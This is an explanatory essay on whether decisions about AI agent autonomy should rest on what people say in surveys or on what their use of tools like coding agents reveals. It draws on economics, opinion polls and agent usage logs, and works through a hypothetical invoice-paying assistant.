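# Stated or Revealed Preferences: What to Base AI Autonomy On

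## The decision to be made and the two kinds of evidence

An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as editing a file, sending a message or spending money. Whoever builds or regulates one has to decide how much AI autonomy to allow, meaning how much the system may do without a person approving or directing each step. Most people who argue about the right amount appeal to what people want. They can find that out by asking people or by watching what they do, and the answers can conflict.

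Suppose a company is about to ship an assistant that pays invoices and sends emails for small firms. The product team must decide whether the assistant should ask for approval before each action. In surveys, customers say they want it to ask. In the logs of a trial version that asked every time, customers approved almost every action. Some of the team conclude that the questions are a nuisance and should be removed. Others answer that customers have said what they want, and that money sent to a fraudster is seldom recovered.

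The blog post *People want recommendations from human experts, but “just the facts” from AI* quotes a study by Yasmin Wiesenfeld and Oded Nov, who found that people wanted an AI adviser to lay out the options and leave the decision to them. But Wiesenfeld and Nov observe that many people use AI agents that decide for them, and ask which fact a designer should follow.

### The terms, applied to the invoices

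A *stated preference* is what a person says they want, in a survey, an interview, an instruction or a vote. A bookkeeper states one when she ticks "always ask me" on a questionnaire or types "never pay a new supplier without checking with me" into the assistant. A *revealed preference* is what an observer infers a person wants from what they choose or do. The inference is the weak part. The log records that the bookkeeper pressed "approve" several hundred times, but an observer has to infer that she would rather not be asked.

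Either kind of evidence can also be used to guide an agent. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) gave AI agents either a person's written instructions or a record of that person's past choices, and had the agents choose for that person. Their introductory example is a traveler who tells an agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington. The agent buys a nonrefundable ticket with an extremely long layover, which the traveler never thought to rule out.

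*Reflective endorsement* is approval that a person gives, or would give, after considering the relevant facts, alternatives and consequences. For the bookkeeper, the facts would include how many requests she answered last month, how long they took, which answers were wrong and what a wrong payment costs. The alternatives would include a rule that neither the survey nor the trial offered, such as asking only about new suppliers. The company can show her the figures and record what she approves. In a *deliberative poll*, researchers do something similar for a whole population by surveying a representative sample before and after its members read balanced material, question experts and discuss the issue. What she *would* approve under ideal conditions is harder to determine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) cites the philosopher Richard Arneson's version, the preferences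 one would have after thorough deliberation "with full pertinent information, in a calm mood", and adds that there seems to be no easy way to infer them from a person's actual preferences and circumstances.

The word "autonomy" is ambiguous here because writers also use it for people. Wiesenfeld and Nov's *Autonomy or Guidance* uses it for the autonomy of the person taking advice. A clearer term for a person's authority over their own life is *self-determination*, which has no fixed relationship to AI autonomy. A shop owner who chooses to let the assistant handle the invoices exercises self-determination and increases AI autonomy. A company that ships the assistant with no way to make it ask first also increases AI autonomy, but takes a decision away from the owner. If the company instead forces the owner to confirm every payment, it reduces both AI autonomy and the owner's self-determination.

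Such a rule may be *paternalism*, which means interfering with a person's choice for that person's own good. Forcing the owner to give confirmations is paternalistic if the purpose is to save her from her own haste, but not if it is to make sure her suppliers get paid.

Three more terms describe what can happen when the assistant does ask. *Reliance* is acting on an AI's output, or letting it act, without checking independently. A bookkeeper who approves an invoice without opening it is relying on the assistant, which may be sensible for a $12 subscription. *Over-reliance* is reliance beyond what the system's accuracy and the stakes justify, such as approving a $40,000 transfer in the same way. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when available evidence shows that it is wrong. For example, a bookkeeper might approve a payment because the assistant prepared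 it, even though the screen shows that the supplier's account number does not match the one on file.

The *catch rate* is the share of bad actions or outputs that a human reviewer stops. It is easy to confuse with the approval rate, but the same approval rate can go with very different catch rates. Say the assistant proposes 1,000 payments, of which ten are wrong, and the bookkeeper approves 990, or 99 percent. Her catch rate is 100 percent if the ten payments she stopped were the wrong ones, and zero if all ten were good.

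### Samuelson's proposal: watch, don't ask

The idea that choices are better evidence than words comes from economics. As Hands recounts in *The Road to Rationalization*, economists in the 1870s explained purchases by the pleasure buyers expected from them. Their successors in the 1930s dropped pleasure and kept only a ranking, still inside the buyer's head, of which baskets of goods the buyer preferred, but not by how much.

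In *A Note on the Pure Theory of Consumer's Behaviour* (1938), the American economist Paul Samuelson objected to economists' remaining reliance on introspection. They had already conceded that "we do not claim to know by introspection the behaviour of utility", and he wrote that many would argue introspection was no better a guide to the newer concepts. He proposed to "start anew" and define preference by choice, without reference to mental states.

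A definition like that works only if choices hang together, and Samuelson supplied a test. The weak axiom of revealed preference states that if a person chooses x when y is available, the same person does not choose y when x is available. (Economists have several versions, which differ in how they treat ties.) Two observations are enough to break it:

- Offered "always ask", "ask above $500" and "never ask", the bookkeeper picks "ask above $500".
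- Offered only "ask above $500" and "never ask", she picks "never ask".

The structure comes from Border's *Introductory Notes on Preference and Rational Choice* (2012). Removing an option the bookkeeper did not want reversed her choice between the other two, so no single ranking of the three settings can explain her choices.

Samuelson worked with shopping baskets. Suppose a shopper buys basket x₁ at prices p₁ and later buys a different basket x₂ at prices p₂, spending the whole budget each time. If p₁·x₂ ≤ p₁·x₁, the shopper could have afforded x₂ the first time but chose x₁. The axiom then requires that p₂·x₁ > p₂·x₂, meaning that the shopper could not afford x₁ at the second purchase. Otherwise, the shopper has chosen each basket over the other. This can be checked from prices and purchases alone, without asking the shopper anything. Later work made the approach practical for real data.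 *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory* (Demuynck and Hjertstrand, 2019) describes how Sydney Afriat showed in 1967 that a finite list of prices and purchases is enough to test whether the buyer could have been maximizing a stable utility function.

Choices can pass the test without being sensible. Border imagines a person with a great fear of odd numbers who prefers $2 to $1,001, and whose choices are perfectly consistent. People can also fail the test for good reasons. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a visitor stays at a friend's house for tea rather than go home. On the next visit, the friend offers tea or cocaine, and the visitor leaves in a hurry. This breaks the axiom, but it is reasonable because the visitor has learned something about the friend from the offer. Customers can learn from a menu of settings in the same way. A customer content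 with "ask above $500" might switch to "always ask" after a new option to let the assistant change suppliers' bank details unprompted, because the customer now knows the assistant can do that.

Philosophers who regard preferences as states of mind point out that many choices also depend on what a person thinks will follow from them. The bookkeeper approves a payment because she believes the invoice is genuine, so her approval is evidence of what she wants only if we already know what she believed.

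On Samuelson's own terms, we can infer almost nothing from the approval log about whether the bookkeeper prefers to be asked. Each time the assistant asked, she could either pay the invoice or not pay it, so she revealed only that she would rather pay the plumber than leave the plumber unpaid. She never had a choice between being asked and not being asked, because the trial version asked everybody every time. Her record also can't violate the weak axiom, because each invoice is a separate pair of options. In lecture notes on the theory, Isaac cites the economist Robert Pollak's warning that the method tests nothing when the sets of options do not overlap.

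It is also unclear how many choices the log contains. Border illustrates the problem with a diner who eats a burrito on Monday, pasta on Tuesday and sushi on Wednesday. An observer could count three choices from one menu or a single choice of a varied week. Similarly, several hundred approvals might be several hundred decisions, or one policy of glancing at each request and stopping the ones that look odd. A bookkeeper with that policy wants the assistant to keep asking, but her log could look the same as that of a bookkeeper who is tired of being asked.

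Most economists never accepted the radical version of the proposal, and according to Isaac, Samuelson acknowledged by 1947 that the older approach and his own could be complementary. But economists kept the habit of trusting what people choose over what they say, and a set of tools for interpreting those choices.

### Why economists went on asking

People can value things in ways that no purchase or trip reveals. For example, they may be willing to pay to protect a wilderness they will never visit. Economists call this passive use value or non-use value, and Carson (2012) argues in *Contingent Valuation* for measuring it by survey. He argues that regulators who leave it out of their calculations in effect set it at zero, while those who ban an activity outright treat it as infinite.

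After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil in Alaska in 1989, Carson and colleagues estimated from a survey that the American public would pay about $3 billion to avoid a similar spill. An estimate of the direct losses from missed recreation was $4 million. Research that Exxon sponsored concluded that the survey method was unreliable. The US government then convened a panel under the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow, which concluded that well-conducted studies were reliable enough to be a starting point for courts assessing damages. Surveys remain in official use. EPA (2024), the US Environmental Protection Agency's guidance on analyzing benefits, lists several methods for valuing most environmental improvements, but only stated preference for non-use values.

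The surveys that earned this support are demanding. The *Exxon Valdez* questionnaire ran to 39 pages, not counting the maps and photographs. Respondents must believe that their answers may influence a real decision and that they will have to pay if the plan goes ahead. Carson argues that under those conditions an answer resembles a vote on a ballot measure and can reasonably count as behavior. A questionnaire that asks customers whether they want the assistant to check with them, without mentioning that this would interrupt them, falls well short of that standard.

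The parallel with AI is inexact but useful. The assistant's log records no choice by the plumber whose payment goes astray, or by a citizen who has never used the product but would like people to keep control of such systems in general. No product setting offers that citizen what they want, so their view can count only if somebody asks for it.

### Where a decision can be encoded

Once the company has weighed its evidence, it has to turn its answer into a rule about when the AI should ask before acting. The company often buys access to a model from a developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic instead of building its own, and lawmakers can regulate both. The same rule could therefore be set by the company, the developer or lawmakers.

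| Place | The invoice rule, written there | Who can reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Default: the setting that applies unless the user changes it | The assistant asks before each payment until the user switches this off | The user, at once |
| Setting that users cannot change | The assistant always asks above $1,000 | The company, in an update |
| Training feedback: ratings of a model's behavior that the developer uses to adjust the model | Raters give higher marks when the model pauses before paying | The developer, by further training |
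| Specification: a document in which a developer sets out how its AI should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Claude's constitution | The model should confirm any payment that it cannot undo | The developer, by revising the document and bringing the model into line with it |
| Law | A person must approve payments that an AI system makes for a business | The legislature, or in some cases a court |

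A mistake is harder to correct when the person it harms has less power to reverse it. A bookkeeper who dislikes a default can change it right away if she finds the setting, but she depends on legislators to change a law. Training feedback is hard to correct for a different reason. It spreads the disposition to pause through the model's numerical parameters, so there is no written rule to delete, and the developer may learn how strong the disposition is only by testing. Defaults, laws and training also interact. For example, a customer may turn off confirmations and find that the assistant still stops to ask because its training made it cautious about money.

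The choice of place also affects what anyone can learn afterwards. With a default, the company can see which customers change it and for which payments. In the trial version nobody could change the setting, so the log holds hundreds of decisions about invoices and none about whether to be asked.

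## What people say about human control

The company with the invoice assistant could fill the gap in its log by asking people. Pollsters have already asked Americans many questions about controlling AI, and the answers seem to favor keeping humans in charge, but the questions are about different uses of AI. Some are about society's control over AI in general. Others are about an employer, a bank or a parole board that uses AI to make decisions about the respondent. A few are about AI that does the respondent's own work, as the invoice assistant does. The bookkeeper can consistently want strict public control of AI, object to an AI deciding on her mortgage, and let one pay a plumber's invoice.

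### Control of AI by society

In a poll by the Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research (AP-NORC), about 8 in 10 US adults called it extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control (Associated Press, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, Fortune, 2026). The sample is good: AP-NORC interviewed 2,140 adults on September 24–28 from a panel that NORC recruits by random selection, with a margin of sampling error of 2.9 percentage points (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers.

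It is harder to tell what the 8 in 10 were asking for. Respondents rated the importance of several government priorities and could rate all of them highly. About half gave technological innovation the same high rating, so at least three in ten must have given it to both innovation and human control. "Human control" could also mean an off switch, a licensing law or a person who signs off on every action. The company cannot tell from this figure whether its assistant should ask before paying an invoice.

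Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published September 30, did include a drawback in its question. Eighty-six percent of Americans supported requiring AI developers to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9 percent opposed it. But many respondents don't see a slowdown as a drawback. In the same poll, 47 percent said AI companies should slow down, and 30 percent said they should stop work on powerful systems until somebody can evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. It would be a harder test to ask respondents whether they would still support the standards if the standards delayed something they want, such as a medical treatment.

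Quinnipiac's respondents also worried more about people using AI to harm humanity (52 percent) than about autonomous AI agents doing so (33 percent). Keeping a human in charge of every system would not do much to prevent harm caused by the person in charge.

### AI deciding about me

Between July 5 and August 1, 2026, researchers led by Rutgers University surveyed 5,154 US adults for their National AI Opinion Monitor. *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 72 percent had used at least one major AI tool and 27 percent used AI every day. The researchers also asked about decisions on jobs, loans, college places, parole and who gets a medical procedure first. For each of these, fewer than one in ten would let AI decide without human supervision, and between 45 and 54 percent wanted no AI involved. Some would let AI assist with these decisions, including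 34 percent for hiring and 26 percent for parole.

The researchers set quotas and weighted the results to match the population, but the respondents came from an online pool rather than a random sample, so the exact percentages are less certain. Still, the error would have to be enormous if most people actually favored unsupervised AI.

The heavy use and the refusal are compatible because they concern different things. Asking a chatbot for a recipe every evening doesn't show whether someone wants AI to decide parole cases. Katherine Ognyanova, who coauthored the Rutgers report, makes a similar point: "using a tool and trusting it fully are two different things."

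People want a human involved even when they are told to assume that the AI is better. In March, another Quinnipiac University poll with the same title, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), asked 1,397 adults by telephone to suppose that an AI tool had proven more accurate than a human at reading medical scans. Eighty-one percent wanted to rely on both, 14 percent on a human alone and 3 percent on the AI alone. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, took this as a sign of distrust. But the question attached no extra fee or wait to using both, and a human who is less accurate overall may still notice things that the AI misses, so choosing both is sensible even for someone who trusts the AI. The result could as easily be taken as a sign of trust, since 84 percent wanted AI to take part.

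The same respondents were much less open to having an AI boss. Eighty percent said they would be unwilling to take a job in which an AI program was their direct supervisor and assigned their tasks and schedules.

### AI acting for me

Pollsters have asked less about cases like the invoice decision. Pew Research Center found that about six in ten Americans would like more control over how AI is used in their own lives, while nearly three-quarters would let it assist at least a little with day-to-day tasks. People who want more control could be thinking of a lender's software or of their own phones, and it is hard to tell which.

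Programmers have more experience with AI agents than most people. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveyed 1,100 developers and other working professionals in late April 2026. Its report, *Agents on a leash* (2026), found that 59 percent used AI agents at work, up from 31 percent a year earlier. Sixty-three percent rarely or never let agents run entirely on their own, and 60 percent blocked them from making system changes without approval.

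These answers describe what people say they do, which may not be what they want. A developer may block changes because her employer insists on it. The 63 percent may also include some of the 41 percent who did not use agents at all, who could truthfully answer "never". Because "entirely on autopilot" is an extreme, a developer who lets an agent work alone for an hour and then reads through the result might well answer "rarely". Our World in Data notes that participants in Stack Overflow's larger annual survey choose to take part and are not a random sample of developers, and the April survey may have the same weakness.

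In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) asked workers directly what they wanted AI to do. They took computer-based tasks from a US Department of Labor database and gave each worker only tasks from their own occupation that they knew well. Workers first talked about their job and about AI, and considered how much they enjoyed the task and whether they feared for their job. They then rated how much they wanted an AI system to do the task, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("entirely"), assuming it could do the whole task. The analysis covers 1,500 workers in 104 occupations, who answered between January and May 2025.

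The average rating was above 3 for 46.1 percent of the 844 tasks. This is a share of tasks, not of workers, and each average is based on only about eight ratings. Only about 7 percent of tasks averaged 4 or more, and about 6 percent averaged 2 or less. When workers gave a rating of 3 or higher, the reason they chose most often (69 percent of cases) was to free up time for more valuable work.

Shao and colleagues also report that an equal partnership between worker and AI was the most common wish in 45.2 percent of occupations. But workers had to say "how much collaboration between you and the AI system would be needed" to complete the task effectively, so their answers were judgments, made in early 2025, about what AI can do, more than wishes. A worker who thought the AI would need her help might have been happy for it to do the task without her.

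Except perhaps for Stack Overflow's, these figures are all American. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analyzes what 1,500 English-speaking online workers in 75 countries wrote when an earlier survey asked them to imagine instructing an AI how to behave. Truthfulness came up in 49 percent of the answers, and most other values in fewer than a quarter. Some people wanted guardrails and others rejected them. Many separated what the AI should do by default from what it should do on request, a distinction that the designer of a settings menu can use directly. But the answers averaged 40 words and give only what came to mind first. Outside the UK and US, the respondents were also not representative of their countries, so the study cannot show how widely people elsewhere share the American wish for human control.

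| Object | Headline figure | Source | Accuracy or cost in the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of AI by society | About 8 in 10 call it highly important that government keep AI under human control | Labow | None |
| Control of AI by society | 86% support independent safety standards | Quinnipiac University Poll, September | Slower development, with no amount |
| AI deciding about me | Fewer than 1 in 10 would let AI make the final call on hiring, loans, admission, parole or medical priority | Rutgers | None reported |
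| AI deciding about me | 81% want both AI and a human to read scans | Quinnipiac University Poll, March | AI more accurate than a human; no cost |
| AI acting for me | 63% rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot | Stack Overflow | None; respondents report their practice |
| AI acting for me | Workers favor automating 46.1% of tasks | Shao and colleagues | AI can do the whole task; no cost |

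### How the answers go wrong

No question in the table includes both how often the AI makes mistakes and what supervising it would require, so respondents could ask for control without giving anything up. When researchers make people trade control for something else, the demand for it has limits. In *Beyond algorithm aversion* (Schaap and Bosse, 2025), 841 participants in three experiments compared human and algorithmic decision-makers in financial and romantic settings. The options differed in how much say they left the participant and in how good the results were. Participants cared about both, weighed them differently in the two settings, and showed little general dislike of algorithms.

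Opinion can even reverse when a pollster adds terms. Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026), a May 2026 poll of 1,501 adults, found that respondents at first opposed AI data centers by 47 to 34 percent. After they heard a list of local benefits, including lower electric bills and 500 jobs, they favored them by 50 to 24. The list contained only benefits and protections, and the network presented the poll at its gala, whose sponsors included several AI companies. A pollster who listed only drawbacks could presumably push opinion the other way, so a fair question has to include both.

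Many respondents also know little about what they are judging. In March, 27 percent of Quinnipiac's respondents volunteered that they had never used AI tools. When the Rutgers researchers asked people whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, the average score was 48 percent, about what random guessing would produce. Daily users scored 49 percent, although 82 percent of them said they understood the basics. Organizers of a deliberative poll try to fix this by informing people before they answer, and an ordinary pollster can at least describe the product to them.

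Wording matters even for simple questions. In September, 64 percent of AP-NORC's respondents said AI development was too fast, 27 percent said the pace was about right and 8 percent said it was too slow. In February, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reported 63 percent for too fast, 19 percent for about right and 2 percent for too slow, with another 16 percent choosing "not sure". The polls differ in more than their answer options, but the comparison suggests that the majority who say "too fast" would do so with or without a "not sure" option, while some of the people who choose "about right" have no real opinion. People can also use the same word to mean different things. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found that some people who asked for truthfulness meant claims with sources, others expert opinion and others unpopular views.

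People also tend to give answers that make them look good, which survey researchers call *social desirability bias*. Checking a machine's work sounds responsible, so respondents probably overstate how often they do it. Only 15 percent in the Washington AI Network poll said they always check AI's answers against another source, though the share among users is probably higher, since a third of Americans have never used a chatbot. Of those who use AI several times a day, 58 percent said they had acted on its advice in the past week without checking it elsewhere. This is more believable than a claim to always check, because the bias makes people less likely to admit they didn't.

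*Hypothetical bias* is the difference between what people say they would do in an imagined situation and what they do in a real one. Schaap and Bosse cite research by Himmelstein and Budescu, who found that people's stated preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice did not predict whether or how they used it. The bias could lead people to overstate or understate how much control they want. A bookkeeper who imagines the assistant may picture a theft and ask for approvals she would find tiresome within a week. The workers in the Stanford study had to imagine an AI that could do the whole task, and may have welcomed automation they would switch off after its first bad mistake.

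### Why a survey may still be the best evidence

Despite these problems with polls, data on what people use cannot replace them for two of the three objects. When a bank buys software to score loan applications, the purchase is evidence of what the bank wants, but the people who then apply have shown only that they want a loan. Someone who fears that AI will escape human control cannot noticeably reduce the danger by canceling a subscription, so keeping it does not show that she accepts the danger. In a survey, she can say which rule she would want for everybody.

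Many developers train their models on people's choices between pairs of answers. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale object that such choices do not let people separate what they personally prefer from what they think is good for the public. A survey can include a separate question for each.

Usage can also be low where demand is high. Shao and colleagues found that the ten occupations whose workers most wanted automation accounted for only 1.26 percent of Claude chatbot usage in December 2024 and January 2025. They conclude that usage records lag behind what workers need. The comparison would be more convincing if it adjusted for how many people work in those occupations, but the general point is sound.

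This defense applies to rules and public risks. It does not make the existing answers precise, and the 8 in 10 might shrink if the question included a price. The defense is also much weaker for the invoice assistant, because the bookkeeper can try the product and change her mind. The Rutgers result is a good reason for a bank to keep a person in charge of loan decisions, but it has little bearing on whether the assistant should ask before paying the plumber. Likewise, a regulator writing rules for parole boards can learn nothing from a million approved invoices.

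### A question that a designer could use

A usable question names the action, gives the error rate and states what supervision costs in time. It should also include the catch rate, since people may otherwise assume that checking stops every mistake. For the invoice assistant, with invented numbers that the company would replace with its own, it could read:

> The assistant can pay your suppliers from your business account. You receive about 200 invoices a month. Of every 200 payments it prepares, about one is wrong, and a wrong payment costs you $300 on average. Checking a payment takes you about one minute. People who check stop about seven in ten of the wrong ones. Which setting do you want?
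>
> - **Ask me before every payment.** You spend about 40 hours a year checking, and about 4 wrong payments go through.
> - **Ask me only about new suppliers and payments above $1,000.** You spend about 8 hours a year checking, and about 8 wrong payments go through.
> - **Never ask me.** You spend no time checking, and about 12 wrong payments go through.
> - **Not sure.**

If 40 of the 200 monthly payments meet the middle option's conditions, and those 40 include half of the wrong payments, this option prevents about four wrong payments a year compared with never asking. The checking takes eight hours a year and saves roughly $160 per hour. Asking about every payment prevents about four more wrong payments a year but takes another 32 hours, and the extra checking saves only about $40 per hour. A bookkeeper who ticked "always ask me" on the original questionnaire could not see that difference.

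The company can reduce hypothetical bias by telling customers that the setting they pick will take effect, much as Carson wanted respondents to believe that their answers might influence a real decision. It can also test whether customers consider the error rate, by telling some that one payment in 200 is wrong and others, who use a version with stricter automatic checks, that one in 2,000 is. If the second group wants approvals just as often, its members may have ignored the error rate, or they may want to approve payments for another reason, such as keeping track of where the money goes. The company would have to ask them to find out.

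## What people do when they use AI and other automation

The trial version of the invoice assistant asked everybody about every payment, so nobody could tell from its log whether the bookkeeper wanted to be asked. Programmers' use of coding agents is better evidence, because they can choose whether to be asked. These agents read files, write code and run commands on the programmer's computer, and many programmers use them. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a user can approve each action or let the agent continue without asking.

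### How programmers supervise an agent

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) draws on two sets of records. The first comes from Claude Code, where the company can follow whole sessions. It divides each session into turns, which begin when the agent starts working and end when it finishes, has a question or the user interrupts it. The second comes from Anthropic's public API, which other companies use to build products on its models. There Anthropic can see individual tool calls, which are single actions such as running a program or sending a message, but it cannot link them into sessions.

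| Measure | Records | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the user approves everything automatically | Claude Code | About 20% among people with fewer than 50 sessions, over 40% by 750 sessions |
| Turns that the user interrupts | Claude Code | 5% at around 10 sessions, about 9% among experienced users |
| Length of the longest turns (99.9th percentile) | Claude Code | From under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026 |
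| Tool calls with some human involvement | API | 87% on the simplest tasks, 67% on complex ones |
| Tool calls that appear irreversible | API | 0.8% |

At the time, Claude Code asked for approval before each action unless the user changed the setting, so a session ran fully automatically only if the user had chosen to stop these requests.

Whether experience causes the change is less clear. Anthropic compared users with different numbers of sessions, and people who reach 750 are unusual. The comparison covers only accounts opened after September 19, 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. People who disliked working this way may have stopped long before reaching that number. Even among these heavy users, more than half of sessions involved some manual approval.

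Anthropic takes the rise in interruptions as a sign that people change how they supervise. Beginners check each action before it happens and have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but people also interrupt when nothing has gone wrong. When the company had its model sort 500,000 interruptions by cause, 32 percent supplied missing technical context or corrections, 17 percent happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7 percent happened because the user already had enough help to go on alone. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more input regardless of the user's experience.

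The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that even experienced users let more than 90 percent of turns run without intervening. They may still be checking the work, since the median turn lasts about 45 seconds and a programmer can read the result when it ends. The study can't show what share of bad actions users catch, because nobody counted the ones they let through.

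The API figures need more caution. Anthropic's model, Claude, used the text around each tool call to classify whether a person was involved. When staff checked the results by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it detected no human, but it sometimes reported one where there was none. Anthropic therefore treats the percentages as upper bounds. They could also be too low, since a customer's employees may review the agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see it. The drop from 87 to 67 percent is more believable than either number, because approving every step becomes impractical when a task has hundreds of them.

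The 0.8 percent of actions that were irreversible amounts to roughly 8,000 in a sample of 998,481 tool calls. Sending an email to a customer is one example. Because the figure is a share of actions, it depends on what the agents were doing. An agent that edits a file a hundred times adds a hundred reversible actions to the total, and software engineering accounts for nearly half of all the calls. An agent that pays suppliers would have a very different mix of reversible and irreversible actions. Some of the actions in the sample may also have been simulations, because the company cannot always tell a real trade or data theft from a test.

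Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. Between August and December 2025, its employees' success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the number of times they stepped in fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. The company also cites an estimate by METR, an organization that tests AI models, that the Claude model of the time could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours. But that estimate is for a success rate of 50 percent. Whether an agent that fails half the time can handle a task depends on how much harm a failure does and how quickly somebody notices it.

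Programmers can often find out quickly whether an AI's code works by running it, but a bookkeeper has no such test for whether a supplier is genuine. The study covers one company's models between late 2025 and early 2026, and its best evidence is about software, where checking afterward is unusually easy. That programmers moved from approving to monitoring is not enough reason to expect bookkeepers to do the same.

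### Approving steps and rejecting plans

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 percent of permission prompts, the requests to approve a single action. The company then introduced automated approval (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, March 2026) and in August made it the default for new sessions on several plans.

By August the acceptance rate was 97 percent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). But the same users rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude presented to them.

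Other records show a similar division. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026) used a model to identify the meaningful decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 and attribute each one to the person or to Claude. People made about 70 percent of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it counts as done, but only about 20 percent of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. Each prompt led to around ten actions on average. Claude took about eight actions per turn when the user kept control of execution, and about 16 when Claude controlled both planning and execution.

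Programmers seem to keep control of the goal and delegate the steps. If asked whether they want to "stay in control", they would probably say yes, and the logs would be consistent with that answer. For the invoice assistant, the equivalent of a plan might be a list of the week's payments, which the bookkeeper could edit before the assistant sends anything.

The two rejection rates aren't strictly comparable, though. Rejecting a plan takes little effort and may only mean one step needs changing. Since most permission prompts are for routine commands, the acceptance rate is weak evidence of how often people catch bad ones.

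In a separate test, the company paid 1,053 testers to work through a coding exercise in which one of the permission prompts contained a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, stopped it. The catch rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Programmers guarding their own files might do better, since the testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose. The company also published the result in a post that argued for its new default. Still, a catch rate that low is hard to explain by the artificial setting alone, and it suggests that many of the 97 percent of approvals involve little review.

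Many users had already stopped answering permission prompts. In June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let the agent run certain commands without asking, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission prompts. But a user who bypassed every prompt might have preferred to see a well-chosen one in fifty, if that had been an option.

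Programmers' own accounts are consistent with the logs here. In a survey reported in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 105 of 202 developers said that they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Of those 105, 61 percent often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67 percent of the other developers, a difference that could be due to chance. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy also approved more actions without a close look. Reading the code carefully lets a programmer find and delete a bad line, but it can't undo a command that has already erased a folder or sent a password to the wrong place.

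Records from after the default changed in August are harder to interpret, because a user who has never opened the settings now looks the same as one who decided to delegate.

### Beyond one company's records

In an independent set of logs, counting interruptions would miss nearly all the times users pushed back on a coding agent. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source programmers who had agreed to publish them. The sessions involve eight widely used agents, although about 69 percent of the data comes from Claude Code. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5 percent of turns, close to Anthropic's figure for beginners, but pushed back in 45.7 percent, often by correcting the agent or reporting failures.

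The same logs show people handing more of the work to agents. Vibe coding sessions, in which the agent wrote more than 99 percent of the code that the user kept, grew from under 20 percent of all sessions to over 50 percent between February 2026 and the autumn. Users kept 65 percent of the agent's code in those sessions, compared with 56 percent when they wrote some of the code themselves. Baumann and colleagues say the higher rate could mean that the code was better targeted or that users scrutinized it less.

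Their security check suggests that users kept more of the vibe-coded work because they scrutinized it less. An automatic scanner found about 3.2 times as many new vulnerabilities per line in that work as in code that person and agent wrote together. If users had kept more of it because it was better, we would expect fewer vulnerabilities. Keeping the code was reasonable if the project was a toy whose owner didn't care about security, as some of these may be. For anything that handles customers' data, keeping it looks like over-reliance.

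These programmers chose to make their sessions public, and only a minority of people use agents at all. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz et al., 2026) examines the use of Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other work. Its weekly users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, and in any given week more than 10 percent of users ran three or more agents at once. Yet among people with personal accounts who used ChatGPT or Codex in a 28-day period, fewer than 1 percent used Codex. The share was 17.3 percent on business accounts. Nearly all of OpenAI's own workers used Codex, but they have no usage limits and many colleagues to learn from.

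These figures are from June, and use has been growing fast, but they suggest that the logs and the polls mostly cover different people. An American who told the Rutgers researchers that AI should not decide parole cases has probably never used an agent. The gap between personal accounts and OpenAI's staff also shows how much adoption depends on circumstances. People who don't use agents may distrust them, or they may have no access to one at work and no task at home worth the effort of using one.

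How much people leave to the AI also varies with the product they use. In the June edition of its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) compared similar work in Claude Code and in its chat and office products. When the result was a blog post or an article, the median chat conversation had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session had one human prompt. A classifier rated how much the AI decided for itself on a scale from 1 to 5, and Claude Code averaged 0.37 points higher. Among conversations with the same model, Sonnet, the gap was still 0.26 points.

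Someone who saw only the chat logs would conclude that people like to work closely with AI on their writing, while someone who saw only the Claude Code logs would conclude that they like to hand it over. People may be choosing the product that suits them, or the product's design may be influencing how they work, since a chat window prompts them to reply after every answer. Usage records alone aren't enough to tell these explanations apart, but a developer could do so by randomly assigning similar users to different designs.

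### People's accounts of their own use

The comparison so far has been between people who answer surveys and people who use agents. Comparing what users say about their own use with records of that use would be more informative.

Anthropic (2025) used an AI interviewer to question 1,250 professionals about their work. Of these, 65 percent described AI's main role as augmentative, meaning it worked with them on a task, and 35 percent as automative, meaning it did the task for them. Anthropic's analysis of Claude conversations showed a more even split, with 47 percent of tasks augmentative and 49 percent automative.

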